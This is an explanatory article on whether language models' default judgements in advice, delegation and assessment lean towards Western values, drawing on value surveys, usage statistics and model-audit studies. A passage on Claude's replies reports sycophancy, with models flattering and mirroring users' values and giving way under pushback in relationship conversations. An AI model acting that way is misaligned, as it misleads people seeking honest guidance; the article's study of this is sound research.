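# Language models as advisers in social decisions, and the Western lean of their default judgements

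## Social decisions, defaults and what "Western-centred" means

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about parents, partners, managers and neighbours as well as about code and recipes. The questions about other people concern social decisions, which are choices about how to treat, answer or judge others, where norms and values matter and no single answer is correct. Researchers have often found that the values in the models' replies are closer to those of rich Western societies than to those of most of the world.

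*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of the values in models' advice, includes a test dilemma in which an eldest child gets a job offer abroad while ageing parents at home need support. The writer, who names no country, asks the model what to do. The job would transform the writer's future, but the younger siblings cannot manage alone, and the community and extended family call staying a duty. The parents say they will be fine, but the writer can see them struggling.

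Almost any reply favours some values over others. "Take the job and arrange care from a distance" puts the child's own choice first, while "stay, or look for something nearer home" puts the family first. Even a neutral-looking list of considerations leans a little, through what it puts first and what it leaves out. A default judgement is what a model advises or chooses when the prompt contains no information about culture or values. Real messages usually contain some. A mention of the eldest child's duty, for example, hints at a certain kind of family, so in practice it is hard to tell a default from a response to a cue.

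### Adviser, delegate, assessor

A model can enter this story in three roles. As an adviser, it answers the child, who then decides. As a delegate, it decides for the child. For example, the child might give an AI agent control of an inbox and tell it to deal with the offer, which the agent then accepts. As an assessor, it judges someone. The child might apply for another job a few years later, and the employer might use a model to score the applications. If the child mentions in the covering letter having once turned down a job abroad to look after their parents, the model might treat this as a sign of loyalty or of a lack of ambition.

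The roles differ in who can catch a bad judgement. The child can read advice, find it alien and ignore it. When the model acts as a delegate, the child may learn of its choice only after the employer has read the reply. When it acts as an assessor, an applicant may never find out that a model scored the letter. The same lean could therefore have little effect when a model advises but a considerable effect when it assesses, so results about advice do not necessarily apply to the other two roles.

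Developers first train a model on enormous collections of text, to which some societies have contributed far more than others. In post-training, they use example answers, human ratings and written principles to turn this text predictor into an assistant. The operator, meaning the company or institution that puts the model into a product, adds standing instructions, and the user adds the prompt. If neither mentions culture, the model's default values have to come from its training. It is less clear which part of the training matters most. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten models, leaves open whether the American tilt in earlier findings reflects the text or the fine-tuning by companies in the United States.

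### Which populations, and which yardsticks

The populations that models seem to resemble are usually called WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). The term comes from Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), whose *The Weirdest People in the World?* criticised psychologists' choice of participants. They cite a count of articles in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of the samples came from countries with 12% of the world's population. They also reviewed experiments that compared populations, on topics from visual illusions to fairness, and found that WEIRD people were often the outliers. Psychologists have been slow to respond. Awad (2025), in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, looked at the studies that one leading journal published in early 2023 and found that only 9% of their 69 samples came from outside the West.

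People who write about language models have adopted the term "WEIRD", but it fits less well than it seems to. Henrich and colleagues' 2010 review examined findings that psychologists had assumed to be universal. It deliberately left out personal values, because researchers already expect those to differ between people and between societies. So when someone applies "WEIRD" to a model's advice, the term identifies a set of populations, but none of the 2010 evidence applies to the advice. Whether the advice resembles those populations has to be measured separately.

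Much of that measuring contrasts individualism, which puts personal choice first, with collectivism, which puts duties to family or group first. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede popularised the contrast in 1980 with country scores based largely on surveys of IBM employees in 1967 and 1973. In his definition, which Komisarof and Akaliyski quote in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*, people in an individualist society have loose ties and look after themselves and their immediate family. In a collectivist society, people belong from birth to strong in-groups, often extended families, which protect them in exchange for loyalty. Hofstede adds in *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on his website, that individualism "does not mean egoism". It means that people expect individual choices. For example, an eldest child who takes the job and sends half the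 salary home makes an individual choice but is hardly selfish.

Hofstede meant the contrast between individualism and collectivism to describe societies. A country's score cannot show what a particular eldest child wants, or even whether that child thinks in these terms. The two are also not simple opposites, and a person can hold a good deal of both. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, a 2002 meta-analysis by Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, treats them as worldviews that draw attention to different issues. Individualism starts from the independence of persons, while collectivism starts from groups that bind and obligate their members.

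Researchers dispute the country scores themselves. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2026), in *Individualism–collectivism*, conclude that Hofstede's numbers substantially overstate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. Oyserman and colleagues had already found that European Americans were no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans, although they differed strongly from Chinese participants. An earlier revision of the scores by Michael Minkov, Hofstede's former collaborator, divides the world north to south. As Komisarof and Akaliyski describe it, north-western Europe is at the individualist end, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia are at the collectivist end, and East Asia is around the middle or beyond it, not far from the United States. A study that grades a model against Hofstede's 1980 scores and reports a large gap for Japan may partly be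 measuring a fault in the scores.

The other common yardstick is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has run in more than 120 societies. National teams interview representative samples of adults, mostly face to face, about family, religion, politics and other topics. In the 2017 to 2022 wave, most countries aimed for an effective sample of at least 1,200 people, with fewer in small countries and more in large, diverse ones. A further wave has been under way since January 2024, according to the World Values Survey (2025).

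One questionnaire item, on whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent, is close to the eldest child's problem. In the World Values Survey (2023) data file for China, from 2018, 62% of respondents agreed strongly and 36% agreed. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for Taiwan, from 2019, 21% agreed strongly, 53% agreed, and about one in eight disagreed. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement), the average is about 1.4 in China and about 2.2 in Taiwan.

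Those averages summarise what many people told interviewers in a given year. They can show whether a model's answers are closer to one population's than to another's, but they do not describe a typical citizen or settle what a child ought to do. Taiwan's 2.2 is close to plain agreement, yet an eldest child in Taipei who asks a model for advice may be among the one in eight who disagree.

Averages also depend on how the question is worded. *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reproduces a map of agreement with a stronger claim, that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Agreement ranges from 93% in Georgia to 16% in the Netherlands. A Twitter user made the map from survey data, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but such a wide range within one region suggests that "Western values" is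 a very coarse category.

Cultural differences in values may also be smaller than this discussion suggests. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three large survey datasets, one covering 67 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high rankings to both autonomy and relatedness, the value of close ties to others. If that is right, most eldest children want both the job and the parents' welfare, and societies differ mainly in which they expect the child to put first when the two conflict. A model's lean would then show most in hard cases like this one and hardly at all in easy ones.

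In a modest but usable sense, "Western-centred" can mean that, on a stated set of questions, a model's default judgements are closer to the average answers of rich Western countries than to those of most other countries. This can be true of a model's answers about divorce but not of its answers about saving money. The label is loose even where the evidence for a lean is good, since the models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* favoured the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, and Japan is not usually counted as Western.

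### Four claims that need different evidence

The inference from "the model leans Western" to "the model harms people elsewhere" involves at least four claims, which are easy to overlook.

1. The default lies nearer to some populations than to others. To show this, a researcher needs the model's answers and, for comparison, answers from people in several countries to matching questions. Advice that merely sounds individualistic is not enough, since people in the country concerned might give the same advice.
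2. The lean persists when the model has information about the user's culture. Here the researcher has to vary the prompt, by naming a country or switching the language, and then check how far the answer moves and whether it moves towards the people in question.
3. The lean changes what users do. This takes an experiment on people, in which chance decides who gets the model's advice and who gets different advice or none.
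4. The lean harms people. This takes a measure of how things turned out for them, plus an argument about whose standard of a good outcome should count.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, models asked to answer from a given country's perspective moved somewhat towards that country's values, but their general lean remained. Naming a country in the prompt may therefore reduce the lean without removing it, and users would have to know to do so. This evidence comes from survey questions, so it does not show whether the lean would persist in replies to a long, personal message about a job offer and two ageing parents.

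A gap between a model's advice and a national average does not show that the advice influences people, who do not simply obey what they are told. The eldest child may have decided already and want support. Even if the advice does influence the decision, the gap does not show that it causes harm. Some people consult a model precisely because every relative gives them the same answer. A child who leaves on the model's advice could feel guilty for years, or could feel relieved that somebody outside the family finally took the other side.

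The order of the claims also assumes that the model is an adviser. A model acting as a delegate or an assessor can harm people without persuading them of anything. If an employer's model marks down an applicant for having once stayed home for family, the applicant can lose the job whatever he or she believes. For assessors, the relevant evidence is therefore that otherwise equal candidates get different scores, and that institutions then treat them differently because of those scores.

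### Default, ignorance and stereotype

A model's reply can fit badly with a user's society for different reasons. The model may lack facts about local norms, for instance that in some communities the eldest child has obligations that younger siblings do not. A researcher can test for this by asking the model directly what the local norm is. A model that passes this test may still advise the eldest child to put their career first when nobody mentions a place. That advice is a default, and more facts about the world will not necessarily change it, because the model already had the relevant facts.

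A model that stereotypes makes the opposite mistake. When a user mentions being Indian or Korean, it assumes that family duty must come first, whatever the user has said about his or her own wishes. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) describe a related failure, over-culturalising, in which a model enforces a generalised norm and ignores individual variation. They gave models scenarios in which a local norm conflicted with a personal preference. The models favoured the preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and the norm more often in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern ones. This pattern alone doesn't show whether the models were stereotyping or reflecting real differences in how strictly societies hold people to norms.

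Borah and colleagues also put such scenarios to people in five countries, and agreement was lowest when participants judged their own cultures. The "local norm" that a model is supposed to respect may therefore seem most settled to outsiders. Telling the model where the user lives, the obvious way to correct a default, can also produce a stereotype instead. To find out whether advice follows the user's country or their stated wishes, a researcher has to vary the two independently.

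Fairness here means that people from different societies get help and judgements of equal quality, and that nobody is worse off because the model's values come from another society. Reliability means that a model's judgement changes when, and only when, something relevant changes. Readers can disagree about what is relevant. If the eldest child asks once in English and once in Hindi and gets two different answers, one reader will call the model inconsistent, while another will say it was right to treat the language as evidence of which society the question came from.

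## Usage records and surveys: what people ask models to help decide

The eldest child's question is fairly ordinary for a chatbot. On 29 November 2026 Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that, according to an internal OpenAI document, users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. An employee gave the newspaper the document and OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders cannot check how the company counted. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story, and Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) repeats both figures, but the figures come only from that one document.

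Hill's main character, a Manhattan hedge-fund worker, uses chatbots to polish his dating profile and interpret messages from dates, and uploads transcripts of the dates to Claude. Hill also describes a couple in their forties who use ChatGPT as a mediator in heated arguments because it slows them down. A psychotherapist in Portugal uploads transcripts of client sessions to review her own work, so a model comments on conversations with people who never asked it anything. Faisal recounts that OpenAI's own model behaviour team worried about ChatGPT's relationship advice, warning that it could escalate a user's emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions such as "Will he love me again?"

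Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a lower figure and, unlike the leaked document, explains how it was reached. The company's researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier then looked for conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives ("Should I…?"), excluding requests for facts or general opinions. It found about 38,000, or 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

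Multiplying these figures out puts relationship guidance at about 0.7% of the Claude sample and interpersonal problems at around 7% of ChatGPT conversations. The two categories probably differ in scope, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT users have ten times as much trouble with other people. Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic and had separate categories for careers and parenting, so a quarrel with a manager probably went under careers. OpenAI may well have counted the same quarrel as an interpersonal problem. The eldest child's message is about both work and family, so it could be filed under either.

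### Why the shares do not match

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of other statistics on ChatGPT use, including those in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), which cover 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of the release's spreadsheets. The largest topic in September 2026 was "practical guidance", with 28.1% of messages, up from 26.1% in July 2024.

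The category includes how-to instructions (for fixing a tap, for example), tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions, so it contains less advice on social decisions than its size suggests. It also probably leaves some social decisions out. OpenAI counts personal communication as "writing", so a request to draft a difficult message to a brother likely goes there, even though the hard part is deciding what to tell him.

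*Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems was the most common work use of ChatGPT in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, with 21.6% of work-related messages. The German share was 19.4%. Requests for advice rose over the preceding year from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work messages. The activity labels come from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and "making decisions" does not separate choosing a supplier from choosing whom to dismiss. Similar shares in two rich Western countries are also weak evidence about the rest of the world, although researchers can now use the data release to study many more countries.

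| Records | Unit counted | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, internal document reported in November 2026 | Conversations | Life advice | about 15% |
| Claude, March and April 2026 | One conversation per user | Personal guidance | about 6% |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | Messages | Practical guidance | 28.1% |
| ChatGPT at work, United States, first quarter of 2026 | Work-related messages | Making decisions and solving problems | 21.6% |

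A topic's share of usage can change greatly depending on whether researchers count conversations or messages. Suppose a woman sends twenty messages about a break-up in one conversation and asks nine factual questions, each as a single message in a separate conversation. The break-up accounts for a tenth of her conversations but more than two-thirds of her messages. If a researcher samples one of her conversations at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the data will leave out the break-up.

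The companies also exclude different people from their data. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that OpenAI's monthly sample of a million messages comes only from adults with consumer accounts. It omits people who deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data. To protect privacy, OpenAI adds random noise to every figure and withholds figures for very small groups, which makes the data less useful for small countries.

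Even two releases from the same company are not directly comparable. The October data reuse the classifier instructions from the research behind OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, but with a larger sample and restated figures for earlier months. The 2025 research put non-work use above 70% of messages in June 2025, while the new series puts it at 67.8% in September 2026. Combining the two would suggest that non-work use fell, but the new series alone shows it rising from 48.4% in July 2024.

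The consumer statistics leave out business accounts, and this omission matters most for the assessor role. If an employer screens applicants or a public agency sorts claims through such an account, that use is not counted. The published shares therefore do not measure how often institutions in any country use models to judge people. They cover individuals who ask for help, plus an unknown number of professionals who, like the Portuguese therapist, may be working from a personal account.

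More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which ranks countries by messages per head. In the second quarter of 2026, use grew fastest in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania, and Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in the ranking. These figures cover all kinds of use, from homework to pictures, so they do not show whether people in these countries ask for social advice more often than people elsewhere. But if default judgements do lean Western, the lean will matter for more and more people whose societies it fits less well.

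### What users report, and what they forget

Asking users directly avoids some of these problems. The widest survey by geography is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Over one week in December 2025, an AI interviewer talked to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked about their hopes and fears rather than particular decisions. An entrepreneur in Nigeria with no savings, for example, thought using AI more cleverly might help break the cycle, but added, "It still depends on me." Answers like this are some evidence that people far from Silicon Valley bring serious problems to a chatbot. They do not show how often users ask for advice about a parent or a boss, and the survey presumably missed people who tried Claude and gave up on it.

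Outside the companies, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a year of ChatGPT conversations, from July 2025 to June 2026, that 73,852 American volunteers shared with researchers. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by the adults in the group. Health was the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. This fits Anthropic's finding that health is the most common subject of requests for guidance, though someone asking about health may only want facts about a rash, with no decision about anybody involved. Because all the volunteers were American, the data cannot show how societies differ.

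The topic of a request is a poor guide to how much of the decision the user hands over. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, classify requests by what the user wants the model to do. An "oracle" request asks the model for a judgement, a decision or a script for a difficult conversation. Other requests ask for material that helps users form their own judgement. "Should I take the job?" treats the model as a decision-maker, while a request for "a good place to start" treats it as a strategist. This matters for the Western lean because a user who wants a verdict gets the model's ranking of values along with it, while a user who wants considerations still has to do the ranking.

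Cheng and colleagues applied the scheme to 68,000 prompts from two public datasets and to 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers donated from their own histories. Among the volunteers' subjective personal questions, the share of oracle requests grew over time. In one of the public datasets, younger users made more of them. The researchers deliberately counted only explicit requests, so they excluded "I am feeling sad" even if the writer was hoping for advice.

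The volunteers also underestimated how often they did this. Many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis of their own prompts, and resolved to do it less. The 52 volunteers, who all agreed to hand over their chat histories, are not a representative sample, but the finding is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people to remember how often AI decides things for them. If other users are like these volunteers, such surveys produce estimates that are too low. They could also distort comparisons between countries, if people in some places are more embarrassed to admit that they asked a chatbot about their marriage.

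Researchers who want to study the conversations themselves mostly depend on the companies for data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data and that their published analyses often address the laboratories' own questions. Public alternatives to this data skew towards casual use. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations, and Anthropic collected the data for them. Researchers could in principle use such an arrangement to study whether Claude advises people differently in different countries.

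### The values in Claude's replies

The largest study of values in real conversations is Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a language model to discard the mostly factual ones, which left 308,210. Claude then read each conversation and named the values in its replies. The researchers counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seems to have shaped the answer. If a user complains of a mismatched role at work and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". No person read the conversations in the main sample, but human reviewers who checked examples judged that the labels fitted 98.8% of the time.

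The method produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, which appeared in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. These values are unlikely to be controversial. They describe good office work and give little indication of whether the assistant would advise a son to move back in with his parents.

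The more telling values appeared in particular kinds of conversation. For example, when people asked for relationship advice, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" came up far more often than chance would predict. "Healthy boundaries" could cover anything from refusing to lend a cousin money to asking a mother-in-law to knock, though it will sound distinctly Western to many readers and does fit the idea of a person who stands somewhat apart from the family. The researchers compared values across tasks and across the values that users stated, but to show a Western lean they would also have needed to know what people in different societies advise in the same situations.

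Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, the company's summary of the paper, also reports how Claude responded to users' values. Claude strongly supported them in 28.2% of the conversations. In 6.6% it reframed them, acknowledging the user's values while adding another perspective, most often when people wanted psychological or interpersonal advice. It strongly resisted them in 3.0%, typically when a request was unethical. Claude was also disproportionately likely to mirror the values users expressed, for example by emphasizing authenticity when a user mentioned it. Anthropic admits that it cannot tell from these results whether such mirroring is appropriate or is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too much.

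Mirroring makes a model's defaults harder to observe. An eldest child who writes at length about duty may get advice that stresses duty, and one who writes about feeling trapped may get advice about boundaries, but neither reply shows what Claude would have advised unprompted. Later evidence suggests that conversations about personal relationships are especially prone to this. In the 2026 guidance study, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships. People also pushed back more often in relationship conversations, and Claude gave way more often under pushback. In a stress test on relationship guidance, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. That reduction is welcome, but a model that agrees less with its users probably relies more on its own defaults.

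The 2025 study used Claude to grade Claude's responses, which Anthropic acknowledges may have biased the results towards values close to the model's own principles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, produced 91% of the original sample. The study is therefore better evidence that values in advice vary with the task than of what a current Claude will tell someone about their parents.

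### Culture, decisions and outcomes

None of these records include the user's culture, and at best they include a country, which is a crude substitute. An Indian student in Berlin who asks about an arranged marriage is presumably counted under Germany. Users do not often state their values either. Huang and colleagues found no explicitly stated human value in 54.9% of their subjective conversations, though they did not try to infer values from hints. Defaults matter most when a user asks for a judgement without mentioning the circumstances and values it has to fit, and a large part of everyday use may therefore be close to that situation.

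The records also do not show what people decided. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned that they had also sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources, and others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic writes that it cannot measure from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. The alternative matters when judging a culturally clumsy answer, because some users told Claude that they had come because they could not afford or reach a professional. Without Claude, they may have had only an opinionated relative to ask, or nobody.

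It is even harder to learn how the advice turned out. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) compared the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users with their use of AI. Wellbeing was generally tied more closely to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The study goes further than counting conversations, but the link could run in either direction, since people whose lives are going well may find it easier to use a chatbot deliberately. It also covers AI use in general rather than particular advice. To connect a piece of advice with its outcome, researchers would have to go back to the person who received it, and Anthropic has proposed follow-up interviews for that purpose.

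## Value surveys answered by models

Unlike usage records, value surveys contain people's own answers to the same questions that researchers can ask a model. Researchers put a survey question to a model and see which country's answers are closest to the model's.

### From answers to distances

Many of these studies use a two-axis cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from World Values Survey data. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), the map draws on ten indicators. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are indices of autonomy and post-materialism, which is roughly the priority people give to freedom and participation over order and stable prices.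 The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal freedom and tolerance.

To put a model on the map, a researcher typically tells it to answer as an average human being, gives it a survey question with its scale, and asks for a number only. The researcher repeats this with different wordings or random seeds and averages the answers. Some questions have a four-point scale and others a ten-point scale, so the next step is to standardise each average by subtracting the human mean and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A weighted sum then turns the ten standardised answers into two coordinates. The weights come from a principal component analysis of the human data, which finds the combinations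 of questions on which people differ most. Each country's coordinates come from its own respondents in the same way, and the distance between model and country is ordinary geometry:

d = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times how justifiable abortion is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and gets five 7s and five 9s. The average is 8. If the human mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, the standardised answer is (8 − 4) / 2 = 2, so the model is two standard deviations more permissive than the average person. After the researcher does the same for the other nine questions, the model's coordinates are (2, 1). Country A is at (2, 0), so its distance from the model is 1. Country B is at (−1, −3), which is 3 units away horizontally and 4 vertically, so its distance is √(9 + 16) = 5.

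Country C, at (−3, 1), is also 5 units away, but it is as secular as the model and differs only on the survival axis. The distance alone doesn't show which values differ. A user in Country C might find the model's remarks on religion ordinary but its remarks on personal freedom very odd.

Researchers calculate the coordinates in different ways. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for instance, weights the indicators equally instead of using principal component analysis, so its coordinates are not directly comparable with those of studies that use it.

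### The first measurements

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models. They collected 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as a national sample would give. After cleaning the data, they compared 262 variables with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

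For their main test, they correlated people's average answers in each country with the model's answers across all the questions, without using the map. This gave each country a score for how well the model reproduced its pattern of answers. They then compared these scores with an existing measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 countries with data, the correlation was −0.70, so the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's. Squaring the correlation shows that cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in scores between countries.

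The similarity followed wealth and development at least as closely, correlating at 0.85 with both the United Nations' Human Development Index and the logarithm of income per head. So the result does not show that the model had picked up specifically American values. It may have picked up values that are common wherever people are rich, educated and online, which might be why Uruguay ranked beside the United States. The model was also an outlier among the human populations on two of the first twenty components that Atari and colleagues extracted from the data. The United States can rank closest to the model and still be some distance from it.

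The same researchers gave the model a test of thinking style, which involved choosing which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together, rather than giving opinions. People in WEIRD societies more often pair things by category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair them by relationship (hair and shampoo). The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This is useful supporting evidence because a developer's efforts to make a model tactful about abortion or religion would hardly affect how it groups everyday things.

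*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The final version, from 2024, compares five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. All the models except GPT-3 answered each question under ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "typical person" and "world citizen". The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that a model nearly always gave its most likely answer. The map's two axes captured only 39% of the variation in people's answers.

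When no country was named, the models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan. By this measure the models look more Nordic than American, and the United States was not among the three nearest countries that the paper lists for GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo or GPT-3.5-turbo. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that worries about survival, such as insecure access to healthcare, put the United States to the left of Australia and the Nordic countries on the map.

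Tao and colleagues found that all five models consistently leaned towards self-expression. The models varied on the secular-traditional axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and there was no trend over time. A user who moved from one version to the next might therefore have found the same emphasis on personal freedom but a different attitude to religion and authority.

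Tao and colleagues also tried cultural prompting. They told each model to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, and measured whether this brought its answers closer to that country's position.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries for which naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
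| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The models' default answers got no closer to those of the world's countries between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but the newer models responded more strongly when a country was named. Naming Jordan reduced GPT-4o's distance from that country's answers from 4.10 to 0.36. But naming the country increased the distance for Finland, from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Taiwan, from 2.40 to 3.94.

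A shorter distance can also be partly luck. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, so a country whose people are near the middle would seem well represented even if the model knew nothing about it. Newer models may do better, since *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* found them accurate about differences between countries, but not about how countries' values have changed.

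### GPT-5, DeepSeek and the models of 2026

These early results all come from one American company's models, most of which are now old. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested GPT-5, three older OpenAI models and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Hofstede's 24-question survey, which produces six scores, including one for individualism. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the six differences in score, and called a total of 90 or less a strong alignment. When they asked in English and named no country, the distance to the United States was 68.5 for DeepSeek-V3, 76.25 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 76.75 for GPT-5. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six versions of the test, even when the questions were in Chinese and the instructions told the model to answer as a Chinese person.

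A model from a Chinese developer evidently does not always answer as people in China do. The study is weaker evidence that DeepSeek's values are specifically American, because it compared the model with only two countries, and a model that resembled Denmark would probably also have come out closer to the United States than to China. Luther and Brown also changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel", since models tend not to answer questions about their own feelings. The answers therefore describe other people, and a model could describe people one way and advise them in another.

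Luther and Brown's *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) widened the comparison to eight models and six countries. Five models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and both DeepSeek models, were closest to the United States. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran. Tao and colleagues, using a different questionnaire, had put GPT-4 within one map unit of Australia, New Zealand and Iceland.

The scoring may explain some of this. Hofstede's country scores are disputed, and his formulas also contain constants that researchers set to fit the range of their own results, so a model's score depends partly on what else is tested. DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States in the first study and 97.1 in the second, so its alignment went from strong to what Luther and Brown call soft.

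By July 2026 *The Economist* had put the map's questions to 25 frontier models, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), which quotes the magazine. Most of the models fell in the self-expression half, and one of the two furthest in that direction was Chinese. The models again disagreed on the secular axis, with DeepSeek R1 and the same company's V4 Flash at opposite ends.

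Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test by Tao and colleagues with twelve models, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o down to small open models that run on a laptop. Ten of the twelve gave enough answers for the researchers to place them, and all ten were in the self-expression half, whether their developers were American, European or Chinese. The strength of the lean varied a good deal, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.28 on the self-expression axis and GPT-4o at 3.66.

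The two models missing from the map had refused some of the questions. A small version of Llama 3.1 did not rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, did not answer about national pride. These questions are among the best at distinguishing one society from another. As developers train models to be more careful with contested topics, this kind of survey may work less well.

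Tests that don't use survey questions find larger differences between Chinese and Western models. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used debate statements and prompted each model in its "native" language. DeepSeek again resembled the American models, including in its low acceptance of hierarchy, but Alibaba's Qwen closely matched the values that Hofstede's framework attributes to China. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models put autonomy first while Chinese models favoured harmony. Nguyen and Ahmad, by contrast, placed three Qwen models on the self-expression side, but they asked everything in English. The difference may be due to the language of the prompt or to the questions.

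### Forced choices and unstable answers

Some researchers doubt that these positions describe the models at all and suspect that the numbers reflect the questionnaire just as much. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had pressed the models to pick an answer. When Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure, three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a valid answer. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were refusals. The quiz cannot score an answer that argues both sides, though a person who wants advice might be happy with one.

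Small changes in wording also moved the results. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when the prompt asked how it "perceives" each statement and (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. Still, both GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the other model in this test, stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

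Röttger and colleagues then had the two models write freely, for example in a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing in prose on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. This difference matters more for advice than the wording effects do, since people who ask a model about their parents get an answer in prose.

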